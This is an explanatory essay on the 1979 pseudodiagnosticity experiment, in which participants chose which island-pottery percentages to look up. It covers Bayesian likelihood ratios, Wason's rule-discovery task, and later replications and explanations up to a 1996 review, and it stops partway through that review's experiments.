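# The 1979 pseudodiagnosticity study by Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo

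## How evidence separates two hypotheses, and what was known about hypothesis testing before 1979

In 1979 Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo, four psychologists at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, published an experiment on how people look for evidence when they must decide between two possibilities. Most participants collected facts whose value as evidence they could not judge, although more useful facts were just as easy to get. The psychologists called this behaviour pseudodiagnosticity. Other researchers repeated and varied the experiment for decades, and some came to doubt that the participants had made a mistake. Following the argument requires some elementary probability theory, which determines a fact's value as evidence, and some knowledge of the earlier experiments on how people test their ideas.

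### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a greengrocer buys equal numbers of apples from two orchards, Hill and River, and finds one loose apple without a label. Either it came from Hill (hypothesis H1) or it came from River (hypothesis H2). The apple is red. That observation is the datum, D, and the grocer wants to know how far it should move her opinion. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information, takes its simplest form when the probabilities are odds:

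P(H1|D) / P(H2|D) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(D|H1) / P(D|H2)]

The upright bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses after the grocer has seen the colour. The first bracket holds the prior odds, which compare them beforehand and equal 1 here because she bought the same number of apples from each orchard. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio. Its top half, P(D|H1), is the likelihood of the datum under H1, meaning the share of Hill apples that are red. This is different from the share of red apples that come from Hill. The bottom half is the share of River apples that are red. A datum is diagnostic if it can shift the odds, and Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, use the likelihood ratio to measure how diagnostic it is.

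Even if the grocer knows that 80% of Hill apples are red, she cannot tell whether a red apple is evidence for Hill or for River until she knows what percentage of River apples are red.

| Share of River apples that are red | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the apple is from Hill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 46% |

A ratio above 1 favours Hill, a ratio below 1 favours River, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, explain this in terms of prediction. The datum supports whichever hypothesis predicts it better, and has no diagnostic value if both predict it equally well. Because the likelihood under River cannot exceed 100%, a likelihood of 80% under Hill keeps the ratio from falling below 0.8. The ratio has no upper limit, so redness can favour Hill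 to any degree but can count only mildly against it.

Crupi and colleagues point out that a datum can also strongly support a hypothesis under which it is rare, provided it is much rarer under the alternative. If 2% of Hill apples reach the shop with a leaf on the stem, and only 0.1% of River apples do, then a leaf has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of Hill from 50% to about 95%.

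The absence of a feature is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio, so the two possible answers to a question can differ in strength. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie gives an example with two equally common kinds of imaginary creature, Gloms and Fizos. Hula hoops are worn by 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos. Seeing a hula hoop has a likelihood ratio of 1/5 and lowers the probability that the creature is a Glom from 50% to 17%. Seeing no hula hoop has a ratio of 9/5 and raises the probability only to 64%.

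Evidence with a high likelihood ratio can still leave a hypothesis improbable, because the probability also depends on the prior odds. If the grocer had bought nine River apples for every Hill apple, a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the odds on Hill from 1/9 to 4/9, and the apple would still probably be from River.

When two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that 80% of apples at Hill are red against 20% at River, a ratio of 4, and that 70% at Hill have long stems against 35% at River, a ratio of 2. If red and green apples are equally likely to have long stems within each orchard, a red apple with a long stem has a ratio of 8. The probability that it came from Hill is then 89%, if the two orchards were equally likely to begin with. The features only need to be independent within each orchard. In the mixed pile, red apples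 will tend to have long stems because both features are more common at Hill, but this does not affect the calculation.

When the condition fails, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice. If, at each orchard, every red apple is sweet and no other apple is, then learning that a red apple is also sweet adds nothing. The ratio for the two features together is still 4, and a grocer who multiplied 4 by 4 would be far too confident.

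Now suppose she knows only that 80% of Hill apples are red and 70% have long stems, and has no figures for River. She can't tell whether these percentages favour Hill, even though both are high, because each is the top half of a ratio whose bottom half is the missing River figure. If the River figures are 30% and 40%, the probability that the apple is from Hill is 82%; if they are 95% and 90%, it is 40%. If she also knew the share of River apples that are red, she would have one complete ratio and could work out how strongly the colour favours Hill or River.

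### Wason's number rule

The earlier experiments available to Doherty and his colleagues came more from the philosophy of science than from probability theory. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that one contrary case can refute a general law but no number of favourable cases can prove it, so scientists should try to falsify their hypotheses. The psychologist Peter Wason wanted to know whether intelligent adults try to falsify theirs when nobody has told them that they are doing science.

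In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They had to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he said so, and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or had spent more than 45 minutes on the task. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

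Most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two". They try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and are told each time that the numbers fit. They could continue indefinitely without discovering their mistake, because every set that increases by two also increases. A "no" doesn't necessarily help either, since 6, 4, 2 breaks both rules. They can reject the narrow rule only by trying a set that violates it, such as 2, 4, 7, and learning that the set still fits.

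The answer "yes" to 8, 10, 12 is certain under both "increasing by two" and "increasing", so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't separate the two rules. The answer "yes" to 2, 4, 7 does separate them, because it is impossible under "increasing by two" and certain under "increasing".

Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one announced nothing. Students whose first announcement was correct had tried an average of eight sets beforehand, compared with 3.7 for those whose first announcement was wrong. Wason also calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to sets that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 for the students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. Of the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, 18 announced a rule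 that included the reason they had given for their first set.

Some students held on to an idea even after hearing that it was false. One announced that the middle number was the mean of the outer two. When told this was wrong, she tried three more sets with equal steps and then announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which is the same rule in other words. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason compared this persistence to magical thinking, in which people blame a spell's failure on a slip in pronunciation.

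These results are weaker evidence of a lasting inability to test hypotheses than their fame might suggest. Of the 13 students who made a single wrong announcement, ten gave the correct rule at their next attempt, so one "no" was enough to change how they worked. Wason thought they might have mistaken the task for a number-series puzzle with one right answer. His stronger conclusion, that some people were unable or unwilling to test their hypotheses, rests on the other nine. The instructions also asked for as few sets of numbers as possible, which is unlikely to have encouraged a long search.

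How people interpret the opening example also affects whether they solve the task. Carruth (2008), in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, describes a later experiment by Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens in which some participants had the impression that the first three numbers were random. 55% of them solved the task, compared with 24% of those who saw the numbers in the usual way. People who take 2, 4, 6 as a deliberate hint have some reason to build its regularities into their rule.

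Researchers have since reinterpreted the task. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that testing cases that fit one's hypothesis, which they called the positive test strategy, is often the better way to find out that the hypothesis is wrong. They also showed that the strategy fails in this task because Wason chose a rule broader than the one people think of first. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, accept that analysis and put the usual first-attempt success rate at about 20%. In their own experiment, they nearly doubled the success rate by training people to list the properties of 2, 4, 6 and test the opposite of each.

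### A simulated research environment

Two years before their 1979 study with Schiavo, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney tried to study Wason's question under conditions closer to real research. In *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1977), they built a small artificial world on a computer screen and asked people to discover its laws. According to Carruth, who later adapted part of the experiment, the screen showed bright and dim triangles, squares and discs, and participants could fire a particle across it by typing an angle. Some objects stopped the particle when it came near, and others had no effect. Participants had to work out which objects had an invisible barrier around them.

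The experimenters arranged the first two screens to suggest that triangles had the barriers, but the dim objects had them, whatever their shape. About half of the participants adopted the triangle hypothesis, and the analysis of later choices covers only these people. They received ten pairs of new screens and picked from each pair the one on which they would rather test their hypothesis. One kind of screen would probably confirm it, while the other let them test a different hypothesis. Before choosing, seven participants heard that a scientist's job is to test hypotheses, seven heard a story about a famous scientist who worked to confirm a hypothesis, and six heard a story about a scientist who worked to refute one.

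Around 70% of the choices went to the confirming screens, and the instructions made no significant difference. The groups had only six and seven people, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. But Carruth ran a modified version of the choice stage with 183 people and six sets of instructions, one of which supplied an alternative hypothesis. Again, the instructions did not change how often people chose the confirming tests.

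Mynatt and colleagues found that participants in the 1977 study did reject their hypothesis when they came upon a result that plainly contradicted it. Their weakness was in choosing which cases to examine. The same three researchers published a second study with a simulated research environment in 1978, and Klayman and Ha list both among the experiments in which people mostly examined cases they expected to have the property in question.

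### "Confirmation bias" in the 1970s and the gap in the evidence

By this time psychologists were using the term confirmation bias, or confirmatory bias, for different things. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, a study of how journal referees judge manuscripts, defined confirmatory bias as a tendency to emphasise and believe experiences that support one's views and to ignore or discredit the rest. This is a fault in weighing evidence that a person already has. In the work that followed Wason, the term referred to a fault in gathering evidence, in which people failed to consider other hypotheses and collected cases in favour of the one they preferred. Confirmation bias is best understood as a family of such tendencies, and a person may show one without another, as the participants in the 1977 experiment did.

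Even the narrower charge depended on how the experimenter classified each test. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, imagine a student who suspects that the rule is "even numbers", temporarily assumes that it is "odd numbers", and tests 3, 5, 7. If the set fits the rule, "even numbers" is false. The student has made a serious attempt to refute the first hypothesis, but an experimenter who compares the set only with the current hypothesis, "odd numbers", will record an attempt to confirm.

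The 2-4-6 task and the simulated environment also shared a limitation, which was that both followed strict rules. A set of numbers either fitted the rule or did not, and an object either stopped the particle or let it pass, so one contrary case could refute a hypothesis. Much of the evidence that people meet outside the laboratory, like the colour of the apple, is more common under one hypothesis than under another but possible under both. No single case of this kind can refute either hypothesis, so to tell which one the evidence favours, people have to compare how often it occurs under each.

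Participants in these experiments also had to think up the alternatives themselves. Someone who tests only "increasing by two" may have no other rule in mind, and Doherty and colleagues later cited the 2-4-6 task as a sign that people pay too little attention to alternative hypotheses. Suppose instead that a person has both hypotheses in writing, has already observed the datum, and knows how probable it is under one hypothesis. Neither task could show whether that person would look up how probable it is under the other, given that they could do so as easily as looking up any other fact. The 1979 experiment, with its pot and two islands, tested this directly.

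## The 1979 study: the task, the choices and the authors' conclusions

In *Pseudodiagnosticity*, published in the journal *Acta Psychologica*, Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo asked people to imagine that they were undersea explorers who had found a pot from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Participants knew two of the pot's features but not what percentage of pots from each island had each feature. They could look up any two of these four percentages before deciding where the pot came from.

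### The explorer and the museums

*The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981), a follow-up experiment, gives the details of the story. Its booklet was modelled on the 1979 one and reprinted the opening instructions word for word. In this version the explorer has a valuable-looking pot from the seabed and wants to return it to its homeland. Only two islands in the area make pottery, and each has a museum with records of the local pots. The explorer can phone the museums from the ship and ask what percentage of their pots share a particular feature with the one he found. The museum supervisors are busy, so each call yields only one piece of information.

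The pot has a wide mouth and a curved handle. The explorer first calls each island and learns that each museum has registered about 1,000 pots. Since the islands register every pot that leaves, the prior odds are 1. Participants made further calls by peeling opaque stickers off the page, which had four stickers, one for each feature on each island. They peeled two, numbered them in the order they had chosen, and named an island.

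The task gave participants both hypotheses, unlike Wason's number task. The islands were invented, so participants had no background knowledge of their pottery that would lead them to expect a particular figure under any sticker.

### What each pair of percentages shows

The stickers on the first problem of the 1981 booklet hid these figures:

| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
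| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

There are six ways to choose two of the four. Two are row choices, which take one feature on both islands. Two are column choices, which take both features on one island. The other two are diagonal choices, which take a different feature on each island.

| Choice | Percentages seen | Likelihood ratio, Coral to Shell | What the figures seem to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
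| Row: wide mouth | 61% and 66% | 0.92 | Shell |
| Row: curved handle | 52% and 58% | 0.90 | Shell |
| Column: Coral | 61% and 52% | None complete | Coral |
| Column: Shell | 66% and 58% | None complete | Shell |
| Diagonal: Coral mouth, Shell handle | 61% and 58% | None complete | Mixed |
| Diagonal: Coral handle, Shell mouth | 52% and 66% | None complete | Mixed |

A participant who peels the top row learns that wide mouths are slightly more common on Shell Island, which lowers the probability of Coral from 50% to 48%. The bottom row alone would lower it to 47%. If the two features are independent within each island, someone who knew all four percentages could multiply the two Coral-to-Shell ratios to get about 0.83. That gives Coral a probability of about 45%, so the evidence slightly favors Shell.

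A participant who uncovers the Coral column learns that 61% of Coral pots have wide mouths and 52% have curved handles. The explorer's pot has both features, so Coral looks like a good answer. But both features are more common on Shell, and the participant can't know that without the Shell figures.

The Shell column looks like equally strong evidence for the opposite answer. Two people who find the same pot and reason the same way will therefore give opposite answers if they phone different museums. In this problem the person who phones Shell will be right, but only by luck.

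Directly comparing the two percentages from a diagonal choice is misleading because it mixes up how common wide mouths and curved handles are in general with how much each differs between the islands. As a result, the larger percentage is Coral's on one diagonal and Shell's on the other.

The layout may have made the column error easier to make. Each sticker covered a pair of figures, so a participant who asked about mouths on Coral saw that 61% were wide and 39% were narrow. Seeing these figures together makes it natural to compare wide with narrow mouths on Coral. To judge where the pot came from, the participant had to compare the percentage of wide mouths on Coral with the percentage on Shell, which was under another sticker.

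### Equal or unequal numbers of pots

Accounts of the task differ on how many pots each island had. Bond, Ormerod and Ball (2013), in a workshop talk titled *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?*, say the 1979 version had 5,000 finds on Coral and 500 on Shell, with curved handles and smooth clay as the features. The 1981 booklet had equal numbers. This difference doesn't affect which choices complete a likelihood ratio, since the ratio doesn't include prior odds, but it matters a good deal for what a participant could conclude.

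With 5,000 Coral pots and 500 Shell pots, the odds on Coral are 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%, before anyone peels a sticker. If the percentages were those of the 1981 booklet, the two features together would lower this only to 89%. Shell would become the better answer only if the combined ratio fell below 1/10. Participants would also have favoured Coral from the start, which might have led them to ask more about it.

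The Coral column would also have some value. If it again shows 61% and 52%, then 3,050 of the 5,000 Coral pots have wide mouths and 2,600 have curved handles, so at least 650 must have both. Shell has only 500 pots, so Coral is the more probable source whatever the Shell percentages are, although the participant still can't say how much more probable. With 1,000 pots on each island, the same percentages guarantee only 130 matching pots on Coral, while Shell could have anywhere from none to 1,000. The criticism that choosing a column tells people nothing useful therefore applies much more strongly to the equal numbers of 1981 than to the unequal ones that Bond and colleagues report.

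### What participants chose

In 1981, Doherty and colleagues wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the 1979 participants had chosen diagnostically worthless data and then drawn conclusions from them. "Worthless" here covers both columns and diagonals. In their 1996 review of the research, Doherty and colleagues reported a "very strong tendency" to choose percentages about the same hypothesis, which means columns. Bond and colleagues, by contrast, describe the 1979 choices as "a bit of a mess".

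The difference between columns and diagonals matters because a high failure rate alone would not show a preference for bad evidence. Only two of the six possible pairs are rows, so people who saw no difference between the options and peeled stickers at random would fail to complete a ratio two times out of three. They would choose columns only a third of the time, so a marked excess of columns would show such a preference.

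A later experiment illustrates how much this can matter. Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010), in *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection*, used the same two-out-of-four format with a story about identifying the model of a sister's car. Half of the 100 students saw the four facts in a different order. Across both orders, 36 students chose a row, 33 a column and 31 a diagonal, which is close to what random choice would produce. The order of the list had a clearer effect, as 80 students chose a pair that included the first fact, compared with about 50 expected from random choice.

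These students showed little sign of understanding that they needed a complete pair, but they also showed no general preference for facts about one car. If the 1979 participants strongly preferred columns, as the 1996 account states, their choices were more systematic than these students' were.

### The standard and the verdict

Doherty and colleagues judged these choices against Bayes' theorem. They wrote, in a passage that Crupi and colleagues quote, that the revised probabilities "can be calculated only if" a person knows the likelihood of the same datum under both hypotheses. Doherty and colleagues concluded that a row choice was the only rational strategy. In the doctoral thesis *Relational information theory*, Bond (2018) likewise reads the 1979 paper as treating a choice of data as rational only if it allows the person to calculate a Bayesian ratio.

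Applying this standard, Doherty and colleagues wrote that participants "actively chose irrelevant information" and ignored relevant information that was just as easy to get. They called pseudodiagnosticity "clearly dysfunctional", a stronger charge than psychologists usually made against everyday reasoning at the time. Much research in the 1970s described mental shortcuts that work well in many situations and mislead in some. In 1981, Doherty and colleagues accepted that most such shortcuts are functional in some contexts, but recalled that they had argued in 1979 that pseudodiagnosticity was "wholly dysfunctional and irrational". They also acknowledged that others doubted whether any such results showed real irrationality, and that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen flatly denied it.

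Even some later critics accepted the standard. Feeney, Evans and Clibbens (1997), in *Probabilities, Utilities and Hypothesis Testing*, agreed that people who have seen none of the percentages should choose two that form a likelihood ratio. They objected to applying the same rule to later versions of the task, in which participants start with one percentage, called the anchor value, and choose only one more. Much of the later dispute concerns those versions, so an argument that participants in them chose reasonably does not necessarily apply to the 1979 participants.

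Even so, calling the row the only rational choice assumes that an exact likelihood ratio for one feature is always more useful than partial knowledge about both. The definition of a likelihood ratio doesn't establish that. Nobody can calculate the ratio from only one of its two probabilities, but the explorer knows that the pot has two relevant features, and a row covers only one. A participant who learns how common wide mouths are on both islands still doesn't know how strongly the curved handle favours one island over the other, and has to ignore the handle or guess. Bond and colleagues later made the missing feature part of their case against the standard.

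### Two facts and one hypothesis

The authors tentatively suggested that people made these choices because they find it far easier to think about two data in relation to one hypothesis than about one datum in relation to two. Someone who has just learned that 61% of Coral pots have wide mouths is already thinking about Coral, and naturally wonders next whether Coral pots also have curved handles. To ask about wide mouths on Shell pots, the person must keep the same feature in mind but switch to the other hypothesis.

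Doherty and colleagues wrote in 1981 that the conjecture, if correct, would be "a central fact about human inference". They connected it with studies of problem solving in which people tend to test hypotheses one at a time rather than against each other. They also cited the psychologist George Miller, who had concluded in 1956 that a little information about many things is better than a lot about a few. In the pot task, the "things" are the islands, and several facts about a single island may be worse than none, because they can make a person confident without a reason.

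The conjecture fits column choices well but does not explain diagonal ones, which require a person to change both the feature and the island. It also concerns a limit on thinking rather than what people want to be true. This distinguishes it from some forms of confirmation bias, the wider family of tendencies to which the 1979 authors connected their finding, as Crupi and colleagues note. In the 1977 simulated research environment, people picked screens that would probably confirm their hypothesis. A participant who peeled a second Coral sticker could not expect the same, since it could have hidden 5% as easily as 52%. The choice therefore shows attention to Coral, but not necessarily a wish for evidence in its favour.

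### How far the choices reveal the reasoning

The participants' choices show what they looked up, but are only indirect evidence of why. In their 1996 paper, Doherty and colleagues discuss an alternative explanation that other researchers had raised several times. Participants might have assumed that the percentages for one feature on the two islands must add up to 100%. Someone who believed this and saw that 61% of Coral pots had wide mouths would infer that 39% of Shell pots did. They would see no point in peeling the Shell sticker and would have reason to look up Coral's percentage for handles instead. After seeing 52%, they would infer 48% for Shell, believe that both ratios were complete, and calculate a probability of 63% for Coral.

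The assumption is false, since the two figures for wide mouths in the 1981 booklet add up to 127% and nothing in the story suggests that they should add up to 100%. But people who made this assumption would be wrong about the islands' pots while still understanding that they had to compare the islands. The 1979 authors diagnosed a different error, and either error could lead people to choose the same two stickers.

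The participants' final answers are similarly hard to interpret. The authors counted drawing conclusions from worthless data as part of the error, and the definition of pseudodiagnosticity includes it. In the 1981 booklet, however, the choice problems offered only two answers, Coral and Shell, so a participant who realised that the percentages were useless still had to name an island. Doherty and colleagues added the answer "can't tell" only on the last three pages, where participants judged the choices of other imaginary divers and explained whether those divers had asked for the right data. Such explanations are better evidence of whether people understood the problem, because a participant might write "Coral" either because they had to guess or because they trusted the Coral column.

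## Replications, training and explanations, 1981 to 1996

The 1979 participants never learned whether they had named the right island, and most never saw a complete pair of percentages because they had not asked for one. Learning the answer or seeing a complete pair might have been enough to correct them. In 1981 Doherty and colleagues tested this with 167 introductory psychology students, who each worked through four pot problems.

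### Feedback and the third sticker

After each problem, every student peeled a label that revealed the right island. The 87 students in the control group then thought about their choices, while the other 80 had to peel a third sticker. Any three of the four percentages include exactly one complete row, so these 80 students saw a complete likelihood ratio on every problem, even if they had not looked for one.

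| Share of students choosing a row | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 20% | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Third-sticker group | 26% | 55% | 65% | 71% |

On the first problem, before any feedback, 38 of the 167 students chose a row, which was a useful pair, fewer than the roughly 56 expected from random peeling. Three rounds of feedback brought the control group only up to the level of random choice.

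Most of the improvement in the third-sticker group came from students who had just been wrong. A student in that group who peeled the Coral column on the first problem, answered "Coral" and learned that the answer was Shell might next uncover the Shell figure for wide mouths. The student would then find that wide mouths, which had seemed to point to Coral, were more common on Shell. In the control group, nothing on the page explained the mistake. Of the 39 students in the third-sticker group who chose a column or diagonal on the first problem and got the answer wrong, 22 switched to a row on the second, compared with 9 of the 44 such students in the control group. Seventeen of the 22 named the right island on the second problem and kept choosing rows to the end.

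The third sticker did little for students who had been right by luck and so had no mistake to explain. After the first problem, 3 of 20 such students switched to a row, compared with 3 of 26 in the control group. By the last problem, all 41 control students whose column or diagonal had just led them to the right island chose a column or diagonal again. With only two islands to choose from, a worthless pair of percentages will often lead to the right one. This happened in 113 of 190 cases in the control group over the first three problems, so students who used a bad method were told they were right more often than wrong.

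In their 1996 review, Doherty and colleagues wrote that students learned "if and only if" they had made a mistake and then seen a complete pair. In the 1981 figures, however, a fifth of the control students who were wrong on the first problem switched without seeing a complete pair, and 17 of the 39 students who had made a mistake and then seen a complete pair did not switch.

Only 28 of the 167 students received credit for understanding the principle. To do so, they had to answer "can't tell" about the imaginary divers who had chosen a column or a diagonal, name the right island for the diver who had chosen a row, and mention on all three pages the need for the same feature from both islands. Of the 68 students who had chosen rows and answered correctly on both of the last two problems, 26 received credit. The test was strict, since a student who gave the reason on only two pages would fail.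 Still, many students seem to have found a procedure that worked without being able to explain why.

### Medical students, doctors and the anchor value

In *"Pseudodiagnosticity" in an idealized medical problem-solving environment* (1982), Kern and Doherty moved the task from pottery to medicine. Their participants were 65 medical students who had finished their academic courses and were training in clinics. The imaginary patient lived on an island, had a high fever and a rash, and suffered from one of two equally common diseases, Type A or Type B. Four percentages showed how often each symptom occurred with each disease. The students could see that 84% of people with Type A had a rash, but stickers covered the other three percentages. They peeled off one sticker and wrote down a diagnosis.

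The visible 84% is an anchor value. It leaves three possible choices, and only the share of Type B patients with a rash completes a ratio. The share of Type A patients with a fever is now the column choice, and the share of Type B patients with a fever is the diagonal. All participants start from the same hypothesis and the same number, so an experimenter can change the number and see whether their choices change. But participants no longer decide which hypothesis to look at first.

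Each student did two problems of this kind, and 11 of the 65 chose the necessary percentage both times. Kern and Doherty concluded that the students sought irrelevant information despite their long training in diagnosis. But students choosing at random would succeed on both problems only one time in nine, or about seven students in 65. The result is good evidence that medical school had not taught most of these students the principle, but it doesn't establish by itself that they preferred the wrong information. The diseases were also invented, whereas a doctor choosing between two real illnesses may already know how common a rash is in each.

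Kern and Doherty suggested that teachers demonstrate the effect in class. Wolf, Gruppen and Billi pursued a related idea, which they called the competing-hypothesis heuristic, in which doctors ask how common the same symptom is in the rival disease. Their 1985 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* used several cases. According to Crupi and colleagues, one had an anchor of 58%, and another combined a low anchor with diseases that were not equally common. In 1988 they studied whether an intervention could improve people's choices. A taught rule has an advantage over the feedback used in 1981 because it supplies the principle that few students worked out for themselves. People might not apply the rule outside the exercise, however, and Doherty and colleagues had left the same question open about their own training.

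Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff (1983), in *Diagnosticity and Pseudodiagnosticity*, judged people's abilities more favourably. They concluded that people generally show a qualitative understanding of diagnosticity when someone else has selected and organised the information for them, although such help is probably rare in everyday life. They also found that it made no difference whether the alternative hypothesis was specific or merely "something else". In a review published the same year, they called the tendency to ignore how likely the evidence is under the alternative hypothesis a "powerful metabias", meaning a bias that underlies several others.

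Thompson and Schumann (1987) saw a parallel in criminal trials. A jury may hear that the defendant shares some characteristic with the culprit, along with the percentage of the population that has it. Like the Shell Island figure, that percentage is needed to judge the evidence, because the match means little if the characteristic is common among innocent people.

### Positive tests and confirmation bias

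In 1987 Klayman and Ha proposed that people use the positive test strategy by default for many kinds of hypotheses. They examine cases that fit the hypothesis, and may also examine cases they already know to have the property in question. This strategy can expose a wrong hypothesis. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor suspects that it strikes everyone who drinks from a certain well and nobody else. Of the 100 people who use the well, 60 are ill, so the other 40 patients are among the 900 people who do not use it. The doctor will find a counterexample 40% of the time by examining well users, but only about 4% of the time by examining the others.

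Let *p* be the share of cases that have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out the same share. A positive test is then (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a negative test to find a counterexample. Here *p* is 10%, so it is nine times as likely. The two tests are equally likely to find one when *p* is 50%, and the negative test is more likely to when *p* is higher.

A positive test can also be highly diagnostic when the evidence is a matter of degree. Someone testing whether a stranger is an introvert might ask, "Are you shy?" Introverts will tend to say yes and extroverts no. In experiments by Snyder and Swann, people testing whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer this in much the same way, so the question does little to distinguish them. Klayman and Ha argue that the mistake is to take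 a nondiagnostic question for a diagnostic one, and that asking about extrovert behaviour is not wrong in itself.

The column choice also starts with the focal hypothesis. But the answer to "Are you shy?" tells the questioner something new about the stranger, and the questioner already has a rough idea of how each type of person would reply. The explorer already knows that the pot has a curved handle. The second Coral percentage only shows how common curved handles are on Coral pots, and whatever its value, it can't complete the comparison if the explorer knows nothing about Shell pottery.

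Pseudodiagnosticity is a confirmation bias only in a weak sense. People seek evidence about one hypothesis and leave out the figure that could show that the other fits better. This can make them overconfident even if they have no wish to be right about Coral. The participants had no stake in either answer, and Crupi and colleagues note that the researchers themselves presented the task as one that controls for motivation. The second percentage could also turn out to be low.

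### One hypothesis at a time

Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993) developed the idea that people attend to a single hypothesis into a theory about working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. In their best-known problem, which Tsiourpas and colleagues reprint, a sister's car is either a car X or a car Y, does over 25 miles per gallon, and has had no major mechanical problems in two years. Participants were given an anchor value, that 65% of car Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, and could learn one more percentage. The column, the share of car Xs without mechanical problems, was chosen by 59%, and about a quarter chose the row, the share of car Ys that do over 25 miles per gallon.

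In a second experiment the anchor was 35%, and a majority chose the row. Mynatt and colleagues reasoned that a high anchor makes X seem likely and keeps attention on it, while a low one makes X seem unlikely and turns attention to Y. On this account, people chose the row because they were now thinking only about Y, not because they understood likelihood ratios. But the row and the diagonal both concern car Y, so a shift of attention to Y doesn't explain why people asked about its fuel economy rather than its reliability. Later critics read the same pair of results as a sign of good judgement.

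Mynatt and colleagues also compared this "inference" problem with an "action" problem, in which participants were thinking of buying car X or car Y and cared about petrol consumption and reliability. With the 65% anchor, 51% now chose the row. The proposed explanation was that a buyer has a quality such as fuel economy in mind and naturally compares the two cars on it. But the percentages describe what the buyer will get, not evidence about a hidden fact, so comparing them doesn't require understanding how evidence bears on a hypothesis. The better performance may therefore have little to do with Bayes' theorem.

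Girotto, Evans and Legrenzi (1996) suspected that the wording had caused the difference. They rewrote the inference problem to stress that the sister was concerned about petrol consumption and reliability, and rewrote the action problem to describe the particular car that the buyer wanted. People then chose the row more often in the inference problem, reversing the earlier difference. The 2010 experiment by Tsiourpas and colleagues, which had no anchor, also included action problems. In these, 66 of 100 students chose a row, compared with 36 of 100 in the inference problems. Reliability was the subject of 48 of the 66 row choices in the action problems, but only 10 of the 36 in the inference problems. This would make sense if the buyers were comparing the cars on the quality that mattered most to them.

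The theory, as restated in the 1996 paper, has three propositions: people normally test hypotheses they believe to be true, they can hold and work on only one object at a time in working memory, and they revise their beliefs using information relevant to the hypothesis they have in mind. An "object" can be a hypothesis, a quality such as fuel economy, or an explicit relation between two such things. Counting relations as objects makes the theory harder to refute, because if someone does compare two hypotheses, a defender can say that the comparison was the single object.

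### Gloms, Fizos and the missing percentage

Mynatt and colleagues needed that allowance because people had chosen evidence well in other experiments. Skov and Sherman (1986) asked participants to imagine visiting a planet inhabited by Gloms and Fizos and working out which kind of creature they had met. Participants saw a list of features, with the percentage of Gloms and of Fizos that had each one, and wrote down two yes-or-no questions to ask.

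Doherty and colleagues measure a question's value by its expected likelihood ratio. This is the probability of "yes" times the likelihood ratio for "yes", plus the probability of "no" times the likelihood ratio for "no", with any ratio below 1 turned upside down so that evidence for either creature counts equally. With equal numbers of Gloms and Fizos, four of the features give these values:

| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | Expected likelihood ratio |
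|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgle a lot | 90% | 50% | 2.76 |
| Wear hula hoops | 10% | 50% | 2.76 |
| Have gills | 68% | 72% | 1.08 |
| Drink gasoline | 32% | 28% | 1.08 |

Participants strongly preferred questions like those about gurgling and hula hoops. They usually chose a strong question that a Glom would probably answer "no" over a weak one that a Glom would probably answer "yes". Some textbook writers in social psychology concluded more generally that people test hypotheses fairly if they have a clear alternative in mind. The pot task contradicts this, since it names both islands.

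The 1996 paper attributes the conflict to a difference in what people choose. In the Glom task they choose a feature and get both percentages for it, so they can easily see whether the gap is large (90% and 50%) or small (68% and 72%). In the pot and disease tasks, people already know the features and choose single percentages, so they have to realise that an unseen number might be as large as the one in front of them. Chadwick and Doherty had checked for other explanations in 1993 by giving both kinds of task the same planetary story and assigning students to them at random. Students still chose well in the question task and poorly in the percentage task.

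The five experiments in the 1996 paper, with 567 students, explored the limits of this explanation. The first tested the objection that people assume the two likelihoods for a feature must sum to 100%. Before the problem, 155 students saw a worked example whose rows summed to 131% and 84%, with a notice in bold italics that the four percentages could each be anything from 0% to 100%. In one version of the problem, students had to work out which street a friend lived on after learning that 81% of the houses on Street X were worth over $100,000. Across all versions, 69 students chose the column, 45 the row and 41 the diagonal.

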